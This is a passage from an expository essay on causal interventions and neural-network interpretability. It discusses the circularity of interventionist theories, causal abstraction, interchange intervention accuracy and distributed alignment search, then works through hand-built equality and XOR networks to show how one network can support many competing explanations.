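| A: mean 2, variance 4; B: mean 0, variance 7; covariance 3 (Omar's first attempt) | refutes neither | refutes both models | refutes both models |
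| A is 1; B is 5 | refutes neither | refutes neither | refutes both models |
| A undisturbed; B is 5 | refutes neither | refutes neither | refutes "B causes A" |
| A shifted up by 3; B follows | refutes neither | refutes "B causes A" | refutes "B causes A" |

Omar's first attempt refutes the true model under both non-circular interpretations. If only perfect interventions count, his action is an intervention on A that raises its mean to 2, and the true model predicts that the mean of B will also rise to 2. It stays at 0 because his clumsy action also changed how B depends on A, but this interpretation doesn't allow that explanation. Jørgensen and colleagues list this as a limitation because such actions may be hard to rule out in practice.

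If only perfect interventions are accepted, Omar's original experiment also cannot refute the false model, "B causes A". When B is always 5, nothing can vary with B, so the action always counts as having cut A off from B. To refute the model, he has to shift A instead. If A rises by 3, then B rises by 3 too. Under the false model, this counts as an intervention on B, and the model predicts that A will rise by only 1.5.

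The single-node interpretation can even favour the wrong causal direction. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin, Z1, influences another, Z2. The only available action that fixes Z2 at heads also raises the chance of heads for Z1 to 60%, as it would if Z2 caused Z1. The other available actions are adjusted in the same way, so the reversed model passes every test while the model that generated the data fails. The actions are deliberately fine-tuned, but the example shows that a non-circular test can be unreliable.

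Another option is to accept only the *simplest* action that would carry out an intervention. If we want to know how smoking affects the heart, we shouldn't study people who take up smoking and rigorous exercise at the same time, because that is not the simplest way to take up smoking. This rule requires giving up D1 and D2, and it needs a measure of simplicity from outside the causal model.

The choice of simplicity measure can determine whether a model's prediction is correct. In another example, a person stands in front of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions and one of the right positions have a reward. A model with only the variables "side" and "reward" predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest action is the least specific one, going left means choosing among the three left positions at random, and the prediction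 is correct. If the simplest action is the one with the fewest steps, going left means always walking to the nearest left position, which has no reward, and the prediction fails.

This matters for Pearl's appeal to the smallest change that produces a given level of obesity, because we need a measure of size to identify the smallest change. Jørgensen and colleagues note that if we take that measure from the causal model, for instance by counting how many of its rules an action changes, we return to the circular interpretation.

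### An older charge of circularity

Philosophers have long objected that interventionist theories of causation are circular. Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions, but his conditions for an intervention are themselves causal. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, grant that this doesn't make the definition incorrect. But they object that if people need causal knowledge before they can make any causal judgement, it is mysterious how they ever acquire that knowledge.

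According to Strandin, many critics consider the circularity fatal. Woodward answers that he never meant to explain causation in non-causal terms and that his theory is useful for causal reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the theory in more detail. An experimenter testing whether X causes Y needs to know some causal facts, such as whether the manipulation reaches Y by another route, but she doesn't need to know already whether X causes Y. She can learn something new by combining the facts she has with an observation of whether Y changes. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how anyone ever learned about causes from experiments.

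The defence seems right, and it also shows that Sofia should have asked how Omar set B to 5 and whether his equipment could have affected A directly. If it could have, she would have had a reason to reject the attempt whatever happened to A. Otherwise, A's response would have been evidence against her model.

If we judge an action by how someone carried it out, we have to give up D1. An experimenter could draw A at random from its usual distribution and separately fix B at 5, and the data would look exactly like those from do(B = 5) in Sofia's model. Under D1, this counts as an intervention on B alone, but anyone who watched the procedure would say the experimenter set both variables.

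The impossibility result therefore shows how much Woodward's reply depends on independent information about the procedure, but it doesn't refute him. Marcellesi similarly argues on philosophical grounds that Woodward's definitions would become viciously circular if the causal model itself determined which interventions are relevant. Pearl's version is more vulnerable to this problem because it requires an intervention on X to leave all other mechanisms undisturbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that these apparently include the mechanism by which X affects Y, which is the one in question.

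A theorist can also treat causation as primitive and define only interventions in terms of it, which Baumgartner describes as one of the two kinds of non-reductive theory. The definitions are then no longer circular, but Sofia would still need a way to recognise an intervention.

The independent information that Omar's equipment doesn't affect A directly must come from a test of the equipment, and that test depended on other causal knowledge. Gijsbers and de Bruin stop this regress by appealing to the experience of acting. In their account, people first learn that doing one thing brings about another, and these judgements generally remain true when restated in Woodward's terms. They also cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's causal reasoning develops in this order.

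However, a free action is not always an intervention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an experimenter sets the needle of a barometer by hand but chooses its position based on the atmospheric pressure. The needle still predicts storms, although it doesn't cause them. Gijsbers and de Bruin can accept this, because they need only a starting point that is right most of the time.

### How far the result reaches neural networks

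With a neural network, the regress can stop at the program. In the rewritten version of the small network, b no longer depends on a. When we set a to 0 on the input (2, 1), the rewritten version predicts an output of 2, but the original network outputs 8.

Our code wrote a single number in a single place, setting a to 0, and the network's own rule for b then raised b from 1 to 4. Someone who believed that the rewritten version described the network could copy Sofia and object that we had also changed b. Setting a to 0 and b to 4 does produce 8 in the rewritten version. But we know from our code, without looking at the output, that this objection is false. We can describe the edit without a theory of what a represents, so the description isn't circular.

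Jørgensen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix on causal abstraction. They see no ambiguity about what counts as an intervention on a neuron's activation. Because the network's graph is already known, even the circular interpretation is harmless at this level. Other causal models would also pass that interpretation's tests, but the program gives researchers a reason, independent of any experiment, to regard one model as correct. Someone who could only record activations would not have that reason. Jørgensen and colleagues consider networks an exception among the systems scientists study.

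The appendix is less reassuring for claims about features. Theories of causal abstraction map interventions on a detailed model to interventions on a simpler one. An action carries out a high-level intervention if it carries out a low-level intervention that maps to it. Jørgensen and colleagues object that we then need to know which actions carry out the low-level interventions, which seems to require a still lower level, and so on without end. In a network, the regress stops at the activations, so we can say which edit a researcher made. But someone still has to choose the map that turns this edit into "raising honesty" or "changing the subject to plural".

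They give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers might try to do by training it on human ratings or by training it to follow a written set of principles. There is no shared understanding of whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention, so a causal theory of model behaviour has to state what else about the model may change.

The appendix also argues that accepted definitions of abstraction don't guarantee correct predictions about actions. Suppose a variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and we recode those values as the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model in which the two digits are independent meets a strict published definition of abstraction. But setting the variable to 1 makes both digits 0. On the single-node interpretation, this counts as setting the second digit to 0, so the model wrongly predicts that the first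 digit will still be 1 half the time.

This objection is weaker for networks than for most systems. A researcher can read an activation before overwriting it, so she can set the second digit to 0 and preserve the first by changing 2 to 1 and 4 to 3. She can also record the cruder edit as an intervention on both digits. The failure comes from a restricted set of actions and an interpretation that ignores side effects, and a researcher with full access to the network can avoid both.

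In another example in the appendix, a simpler model predicts better than a detailed one. X3 equals the sum of X1 and X2 plus noise, and some of the available actions fix X1 and X2 together. On the single-node interpretation, these actions refute the detailed model, because fixing both variables counts as fixing X1 alone, and the model predicts that X2 will keep varying. If we replace X1 and X2 with their sum, the simpler model correctly predicts the result of every action, although it isn't a valid abstraction under the same definition. The sum works for the same reason total cholesterol did in Spirtes and Scheines's second example.

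Learned explanations of networks are closer to Sofia's position. An alignment map converts the activations into new variables, and its inverse converts a change in one of those variables into an edit to the activations. The map therefore defines both the variable and what it means to intervene on it.

In the invented network with S = h1 + h2 and output y = h1, whether S causes y depends on which other variable we pair it with to describe the activations. If we use S and h2, the output is S − h2, and S is a cause of y. If we use S and h1, the output is h1, and S is not a cause of y. Under each description, we intervene by raising S while holding the other variable fixed. Each description correctly predicts what its own edit does to y, so running more such edits will never decide between them.

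Both researchers can announce their edits in advance, so neither is making excuses. Training an alignment map allows a milder form of the excuse, because the training procedure searches for a function whose edits have the results that the proposed algorithm predicts. When an edit fails, the procedure tries another function, and the failure doesn't count against the algorithm. The researcher can then hold the map fixed and test it on new inputs, where it may fail, a risk Sofia never took. How strongly a success supports the algorithm depends on how many functions the search could include and whether it would have found one just as easily for a different algorithm.

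## A hand-built equality network with two causal graphs

An alignment map is easiest to examine on a network whose weights someone chose by hand to carry out a known algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a network for a psychology task called hierarchical equality. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. Two circles followed by two squares are alike, and so are a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon. Two circles followed by a star and a moon are not. Humans and chimpanzees can do the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Psychologists use it to test abstract thought because the answer depends on a relation between relations.

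In the hand-built version each object is a 0 or a 1, and the network has to decide whether "x1 = x2" has the same truth value as "x3 = x4". The obvious algorithm makes two comparisons and then compares the results. As a causal model, which we can call M, it has these rules:

- B1 = 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if x3 = x4, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

### The weights and one interchange intervention

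The network has two inner layers of four units each. The weights of the first layer are all 1, −1 or 0, and they give these rules:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference between x1 and x2, so it is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. The second layer uses the two sums:

- g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
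- g3 = h1 + h2 and g4 = h3 + h4

The network outputs y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4). A value of 0 means the pairs are alike, and a positive value means they are not.

One copy of the paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which can't be right, because the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ and the network would wrongly answer "no". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a larger version of the network, and their formula for its output has the minus signs. The first two terms would be enough for inputs of 0 and 1, but the other two are needed when objects are coded by other numbers, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts.

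The table gives two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention, in which h1 and h2 take the values they have on the other input.

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) with h1, h2 from (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

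M gives the same result. On (0, 0, 1, 0), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. If we replace B1 with its value on (1, 0, 0, 1), which is 0, then B1 and B2 are equal and C becomes 1.

### Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and translation

The theory of causal abstraction says what this agreement has to amount to before M counts as a correct simplification of the network. The most general definition, *exact transformation*, uses two maps. The state map τ turns a complete record of a network run into values for M's variables, and the intervention map ω turns each permitted edit to the network into an intervention on M. We can edit the network, run it and translate the outcome with τ, or we can translate the edit with ω, apply it to M and run M. M is an exact transformation of the network N if both routes always end in the same place:

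τ(Run(N after edit i)) = Run(M after intervention ω(i))

For the last row of the table, τ gives B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. The map ω turns the edit into do(B1 = 0), and running M under that intervention gives the same three values. Both the inner variables and the output have to agree.

This definition places few limits on the maps. *Constructive abstraction* also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and to take a value that depends only on that group. Here h1 and h2 belong to B1, h3 and h4 belong to B2, and y belongs to C. No variable of M corresponds to the second layer. B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2, and B2 is 1 when h3 equals h4.

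We can show that M is a constructive abstraction of the network without checking every edit. After any interchange intervention on the first layer, the output depends only on h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. Each sum is 0 or 1, so there are four cases. The output is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they aren't, as M requires. *Causal Abstraction* provides code that checks all the cases for its larger network, whose objects are three shapes: 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 pairs of inputs for edits to one equality, and 81³ = 531,441 triples for edits to both.

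The agreement holds only for values that some input can produce. If we set h1 and h2 both to 5, the rule "B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2" classifies the first pair as matching, but the later weights respond to the sum, 10, as they would to a large mismatch. If the second pair matches, y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the network outputs "no", whereas M outputs "yes". To avoid this, the theory leaves the map undefined for values that never occur.

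A *translation* re-expresses the network's variables without losing information. For example, we can replace h1 and h2 with their sum s and their difference d. Only s affects the later layer, so B1 now corresponds to s alone and is 1 when s is 0.

To set s to 1 while leaving d alone, we have to replace the rule for h1 with (1 + x1 − x2)/2 and the rule for h2 with (1 − x1 + x2)/2. This edit is unusual because the new rules still depend on the inputs instead of fixing h1 and h2 at constants. When x1 and x2 are both 0, for instance, h1 and h2 both become 0.5. Geiger and colleagues call any such change of rules an *interventional*. They require the permitted interventionals to combine as ordinary interventions do, so edits to two different variables give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same variable overrides the first. Every translation comes with a set of edits that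 satisfies both requirements.

They then define a system as implementing an algorithm if some translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only linear ones (those that take weighted sums) or all of them. This choice matters because, with no restriction, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm.

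### Interchange intervention accuracy and learned rotations

Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how well they match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. If the network starts by adding the first two, then copying that partial sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) should give 9 + 5 = 14.

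IIA depends on the alignment as well as the network. In the hand-built network, copying h1 and h2 together gives the result M predicts for all 256 pairs of base and source inputs, so the IIA for B1 is 100%. If we align B1 with h1 alone, the result matches M's prediction for only 176 of the 256 pairs, and IIA is 69%, because h1 detects a mismatch only when x1 is the larger number. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher aligned the variable with the wrong set of neurons.

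An intervention can also target the wrong place by using the wrong coordinates. The small true-or-false network from the first section computes "and", but its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees before adding them, so each unit carries a mixture of both. Copying the first unit from a run on [1, 1] into a run on [0, 1] changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The output rises only to about −0.26, which still counts as "false", whereas an algorithm that stored the first input in that unit would return "true". If we rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the output becomes 0.08, which counts as "true". *Finding Alignments* calls this a distributed interchange intervention.

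*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. DAS starts with some rotation, performs distributed interchange interventions, and adjusts the rotation step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to those the algorithm predicts. Neither the network nor the algorithm changes during the search.

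The paper's main test used a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples, with a random list of numbers standing for each object. It reached perfect accuracy, including on objects it had not met in training. These are the best IIA scores for its first layer:

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best match to groups of whole neurons | Whole-neuron alignment closest to the DAS rotation |
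|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first two rows are compatible, because a model with only the first equality is M without B2. The failure in the third row makes the result more informative, because DAS did not succeed with every algorithm that solves the task. A second search within the dimensions for the first equality also failed to find the first object's identity, with an IIA of about 0.5. In deeper layers, the score for both equalities fell to between 0.49 and 0.67, as expected if the network had already combined them.

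The scores are the best of three searches, measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they provide little evidence about new inputs. Even a score of 1.00 can support a wrong description of what the network represents. In the paper's other experiment, a language model predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second search split that representation almost perfectly into two records of which words had occurred, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

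### The same computation with a different graph

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second causal model, M*, that gives the same answer as M on every input:

- D1 = 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0
- D2 = 1 if "x1 = x2" has the same truth value as "x3 = x4", otherwise 0
- C = D2

In M*, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but no arrow leads out of it.

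We can turn M* into M by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This map loses no information, because D1 is B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. M and M* are therefore translations of each other.

Yet the two graphs seem to disagree about whether the first equality affects the answer. In M, changing B1 while holding B2 fixed always changes C. In M*, changing D1 while holding D2 fixed never does. B1 and D1 are the same quantity, so both edits turn "the first pair matches" from true to false and hold "everything else" fixed. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0) they do the following:

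| Edit | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 set to 0, B2 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 set to 0, D2 held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two edits are different, because changing B1 while holding B2 fixed also changes D2, and changing D1 while holding D2 fixed also changes B2. Each graph correctly predicts the result of both edits once we describe them in that graph's variables, so the two claims don't contradict each other. The phrase "change the first equality and nothing else" was incomplete because it didn't list the other variables, as with the sum S in the earlier invented network.

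An edit that looks simple in one graph can look contrived in the other. To carry out do(B1 = 0) in M*, we fix D1 at 0 and change the rule for D2 so that it is 1 exactly when x3 and x4 differ. For do(B1 = 1), we fix D1 at 1 and make D2 equal to 1 exactly when x3 and x4 match. (The copy of the paper with the wrong sign in its weights also gives this second edit for B1 = 0.) Someone who thinks M* is the real mechanism will find it odd to call either edit a change to a single variable, and someone who starts from M will have the same complaint about changing D1 alone, because that requires a new rule for B2.

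### Both graphs in the hand-built network

We can find both graphs in the hand-built network. M describes the first layer. For M*, we translate the second layer by replacing g4 with z = g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4, the weighted sum that determines the output, and keeping g1, g2 and g3. Let D1 be 1 when g3 is 0, which happens when the first pair matches, and let D2 be 1 when z is 0 or less. In the translated network, the output depends on z alone, and M* is a constructive abstraction of that network.

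In these coordinates, changing D1 while holding D2 fixed means raising g3 by 1 and lowering g4 by 1. On (0, 0, 1, 0), this changes the second layer from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0). The sum z is still 0.01, and the answer is still "no". In the first layer, changing B1 while holding B2 fixed means setting h1 to 1, which changes the answer to "yes".

We can also make the same change to D1 and D2 with a combination that an input does produce. If we copy the entire second layer from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), it becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), D1 is 0, D2 is still 0, and the answer is again "no". This addresses the possible objection that no input produces (0, 1, 1, 0), whereas every first-layer edit in the earlier table leads to values that do occur together.

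Restricting translations to linear ones doesn't exclude M* here either, because z is a weighted sum of the units. Even allowing only rotations, the kind of map DAS searches for, wouldn't exclude it. The weighted sum 0.99·g1 + g3 is at right angles to z and is 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so it can replace g3. The network can therefore have a perfect IIA for M in one layer and a perfect IIA for M* in another. *Finding Alignments* did not include M* among the alternatives it tested on the trained network.

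For this network, the program still gives some reason to prefer M. The computation graph shows the two equalities in separate units before the network computes the answer, and M* leaves out how the network computes D2. A fuller graph would contain B1 and B2 in the first layer, and D2 and an unused record of the first equality in the second. M and M* are then partial descriptions of different stages, and they conflict only if someone takes M* to mean that the network never uses the first equality.

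That resolution requires a stage at which the equalities are separate. Suppose a device works the way M* is drawn, reading D2 from a table of sixteen answers and computing D1 separately. No part of the device holds B2. The map still turns it into M, and under the definition above, the device implements M if the permitted translations include that map.

### Implementation and good explanation

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the strong intuition that such a device does not run the algorithm M, but they keep their definition of implementation and attribute the intuition to our sense of what makes a good explanation. They argue that a translation gives everything one could ask for on an interventionist view, because the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every edit in the corresponding set, and a researcher can change one of its variables without changing the others. Rejecting the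 translation because its variables are unnatural or don't represent anything would require a principle that interventionism doesn't contain.

An appeal to representation has its own difficulty, because whether a state is wrong can depend on which causal model we prefer. On the paper's account, an inner state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. Suppose a network agrees with M except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. The network misrepresents the faces if we judge it by M, but it makes no error under another causal model that includes the exception in its rule for B2 and fits the network exactly. We can call the exception an error only if we already prefer M, which is simpler but fits slightly worse.

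They propose that prediction should guide the preference. A translated graph would be complete if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But usually we have seen only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs, or after further training, on a task that nobody has fully specified.

In their example, a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes followed by a pair of faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses M, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to treat "up" and "down" as new values for the second pair, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the child fails, the inner state we called B2 represented at most the sameness of faces.

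The argument needs one refinement, because M and M* give the same answer on every input for which both have rules. Their predictions can differ only when we have reason to expect the system to change one rule at a time. Suppose we teach a learner about arrows using only trials in which the first pair matches, and then test it on trials in which the first pair differs. If it compares the second pair separately, as in M, what it learned should carry over. If it looks up the final answer for each combination of four objects, as in the table version of M*, it will have learned no entries for the new trials. Such an experiment could support one graph over the other, with evidence from learning as well as from edits to a finished network.

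There is some evidence that a model's internal variables help with such predictions. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger and colleagues, found that using linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version gives the prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Choosing between M and M*, however, would require directly comparing what each implies about the new cases.

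Linear maps may do well because a later layer can easily use information stored linearly, but this depends on the network. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, for example, store them non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restriction may vary with the kind of system and the task. On their account, a network can therefore implement both graphs, and the question of which explains it better has no answer until we say what we want to predict. The answer then depends on how the network behaves and learns.

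### Which changes of representation preserve an abstraction

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) make precise what goes wrong between M and M*. They start from a constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of variables, and ask which lossless changes of representation are certain to preserve it. The abstraction survives only if each concept still depends on a single block and setting a concept still means writing fixed values into that block.

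They prove that every abstraction built on the blocks survives a change that re-expresses each block separately and then, if desired, moves variables to new positions, provided that the record of which block belongs to which concept moves with them. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

Replacing h1 and h2 with their sum and difference is safe because both units belong to B1, but the map between M and M* is not safe because B2 depends on both D1 and D2. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the failure with a map of nearly the same form. It turns two binary variables, X1 and X2, into Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and Y2, which equals X2. Setting X1 to 0 then means setting Y1 to the current value of Y2 instead of to a constant. The transformation is still exact if we also translate the edits, but it is no longer constructive.

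An unsafe change of representation can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose a concept records whether two variables in its block differ, and the change flips both of them whenever a variable in another block is 1. Flipping both doesn't affect whether they differ, so the concept keeps its value. The theorem guarantees only that some other abstraction on the same blocks fails.

In a small experiment with invented data, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They chose one as a reference and kept the four others that reconstructed the data well enough. By matching blocks between networks, they could transfer an edit designed to change one concept in the reference network to all four, with errors only slightly larger than those of ordinary reconstruction. Each concept left out some of the detail in its block, so many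 edits would have set it to the required value, just as different changes can produce the same total cholesterol. The researchers therefore had to add a rule for choosing among the edits, and used the one closest to the block's current values.

The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, and it covers only deterministic models, exact abstractions and edits to whole blocks. It also gives no reason to prefer M or M*, since moving from blocks B1 and B2 to D1 and D2 is as unsafe as moving in the other direction. Researchers who agree on the blocks can therefore use different coordinates inside them and still mean the same thing by an intervention on a concept, but those who disagree about the blocks need other evidence to decide which graph to use.

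## A small XOR network and its many explanations

The hand-built equality network had a designer, and knowing the intended algorithm told us where to look for it. Nobody plans the intermediate steps of a trained network. Exclusive or (XOR) is a convenient function for studying what researchers can recover in that case. It returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Two formulas for it are:

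1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give the correct output on all four possible inputs, so further observation of the behaviour can't favour either. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. But the formulas differ as causal models. On the input (1, 1), setting the step "A and B" to 0 changes the first model's output to 1, while the second model has no such step.

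In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count 56 formulas for XOR that use only "and", "or" and "not" and are at most three levels deep. They then ask whether looking inside a network narrows these candidates to one. Researchers often write as if it does when they refer to "the circuit" for a task.

### Two orders of search

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It has two inputs, two inner layers of three units each and one output, which makes it small enough for a computer to list every circuit in it. To explain the network, researchers have to identify which algorithm it runs and where each step happens, and they can look for these in either order.

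In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues took each possible circuit, deleted every unit and connection outside it, and ran what was left as a complete network. A circuit was perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then interpreted its units layer by layer. For each unit, they looked for a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s so that some logic gate, applied to the labels of the units feeding into it, always gives the unit's own label. If no gate worked, they dropped that interpretation, and if several did, they pursued each one. They treated interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same.

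The algorithm-first search begins with a formula. Méloux and colleagues tried every mapping from the formula's intermediate gates to groups of units and measured each mapping's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A mapping was perfect if the network's output matched the formula's after every interchange intervention. They counted only perfect mappings that no other mapping contains, which they call minimal.

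The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas on this network. Both had perfect mappings, and 159 of these mappings were minimal.

The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks and widened the inner layers from two units to five. Excluding networks in which a search found nothing, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts from the circuit-first search are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Some of the growth is combinatorial, because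 if an extra unit makes no difference to the answer, every circuit that passes without it also passes with it.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell with each added gate up to four, then showed no clear change. Training on noisy inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

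They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers form a small network of the same kind as before, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. Under the paper's definition, the earlier layers as a whole count as one valid circuit, so the full classifier also has at least 3,209. The problem can therefore occur in a network trained on images, but the part they could search was still tiny.

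### Rivals or redescriptions

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, most of the thousands of explanations conflict, but this does not settle whether they disagree about anything in the network. Readers can check using the paper's appendix, which lists some of the explanations for a second XOR network of the same size. That network had 59 perfect circuits with a total of 114,230 interpretations, and four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings.

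The first of those four formulas is "not (A and B), and also (A or B)". The second is "not ((A and B) or (neither A nor B))". The two are equivalent by De Morgan's law. They also use the same units, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the twelve mappings listed for the four formulas amount to six different placements.

The interpretations of a single circuit need a closer look. The appendix lists all 24 for a circuit with two units in each inner layer. We can work out from the listed thresholds how each unit responds:

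| Unit | Lowest activation | Middle | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | both inputs 1 | one input 1 | both inputs 0 |
| Layer 1, second | both inputs 1 | one input 1 | both inputs 0 |
| Layer 2, first | one input 1 | both inputs 0 | both inputs 1 |
| Layer 2, second | both inputs 1 | both inputs 0 | one input 1 |

Every unit has three activation levels, but a logic gate has only two values, so each interpretation needs a threshold to divide the levels into two groups. The first unit computes "not both" if the threshold is low and "neither" if it is high. Its activation carries both pieces of information because it falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. The possible thresholds give six ways of labelling the four units.

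Each of the six labellings comes with four sets of rules, which makes 24 interpretations. The four sets differ only for combinations of labels that no input produces. For instance, in the first interpretation listed, the output is 1 whenever the first unit of layer 2 is labelled 0. The second also requires the other unit to be labelled 1. The two rules disagree only when both units are labelled 0, which never happens in an ordinary run.

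On ordinary inputs, the 24 interpretations describe the same activations in different ways, but they make conflicting predictions about edits. Suppose we run the circuit on (1, 1) and replace the activation of the first unit in layer 2 with its value from a run on (0, 1). Under the labelling that the first two interpretations share, both units are now 0. The first interpretation predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0. At least one of them is wrong, and a single run of the edited circuit would show which.

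We can also test the choice between "not both" and "neither" by copying the first unit of layer 1 from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1). The unit's value stays the same on the "not both" reading and changes on the "neither" reading, so interpretations that differ only in this choice predict different outputs.

The circuit-first search never made these edits, because its criterion for an interpretation uses only activations from ordinary runs. The algorithm-first search tests interchange interventions, and it found 12 mappings in the same network. That number isn't strictly comparable with 114,230, since the two searches count different things and the algorithm-first search was limited to 56 formulas. But much of the larger number probably consists of claims that nobody had tried to refute.

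More than one explanation can remain even after testing with edits. In the second network, two units of the first layer can each play the role of "A or B" in the first formula with a perfect IIA. Both results are true as claims about edits, and they conflict only if someone says that one of these units is *the* place where the network computes "A or B".

### Running a circuit with the rest deleted

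A perfect circuit shows that certain parts are enough to compute XOR when they run alone, but not that the complete network computes XOR that way. Suppose two units each compute XOR, and the output is 1 if either of them is active. Deleting either unit leaves a perfect circuit, so the network contains two such circuits, but the complete network uses both units. The output can also depend on parts that a perfect circuit leaves out. If one unit always adds 5 to the output and another always subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output by 5.

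Deleting a part also means choosing what replaces it, and in larger models much depends on this choice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must produce the target. A search algorithm replaced what each connection between components carried with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated ones. It removed the connection if this made little difference to the output.

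When Bayat Makou and colleagues used values from the corrupted prompt for everything outside a circuit, the circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When they used zeros instead, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. The claim that a circuit performs the task on its own is therefore incomplete until we know what values the other components were given. In the XOR experiment, the other components contributed nothing, which never happens in the trained network.

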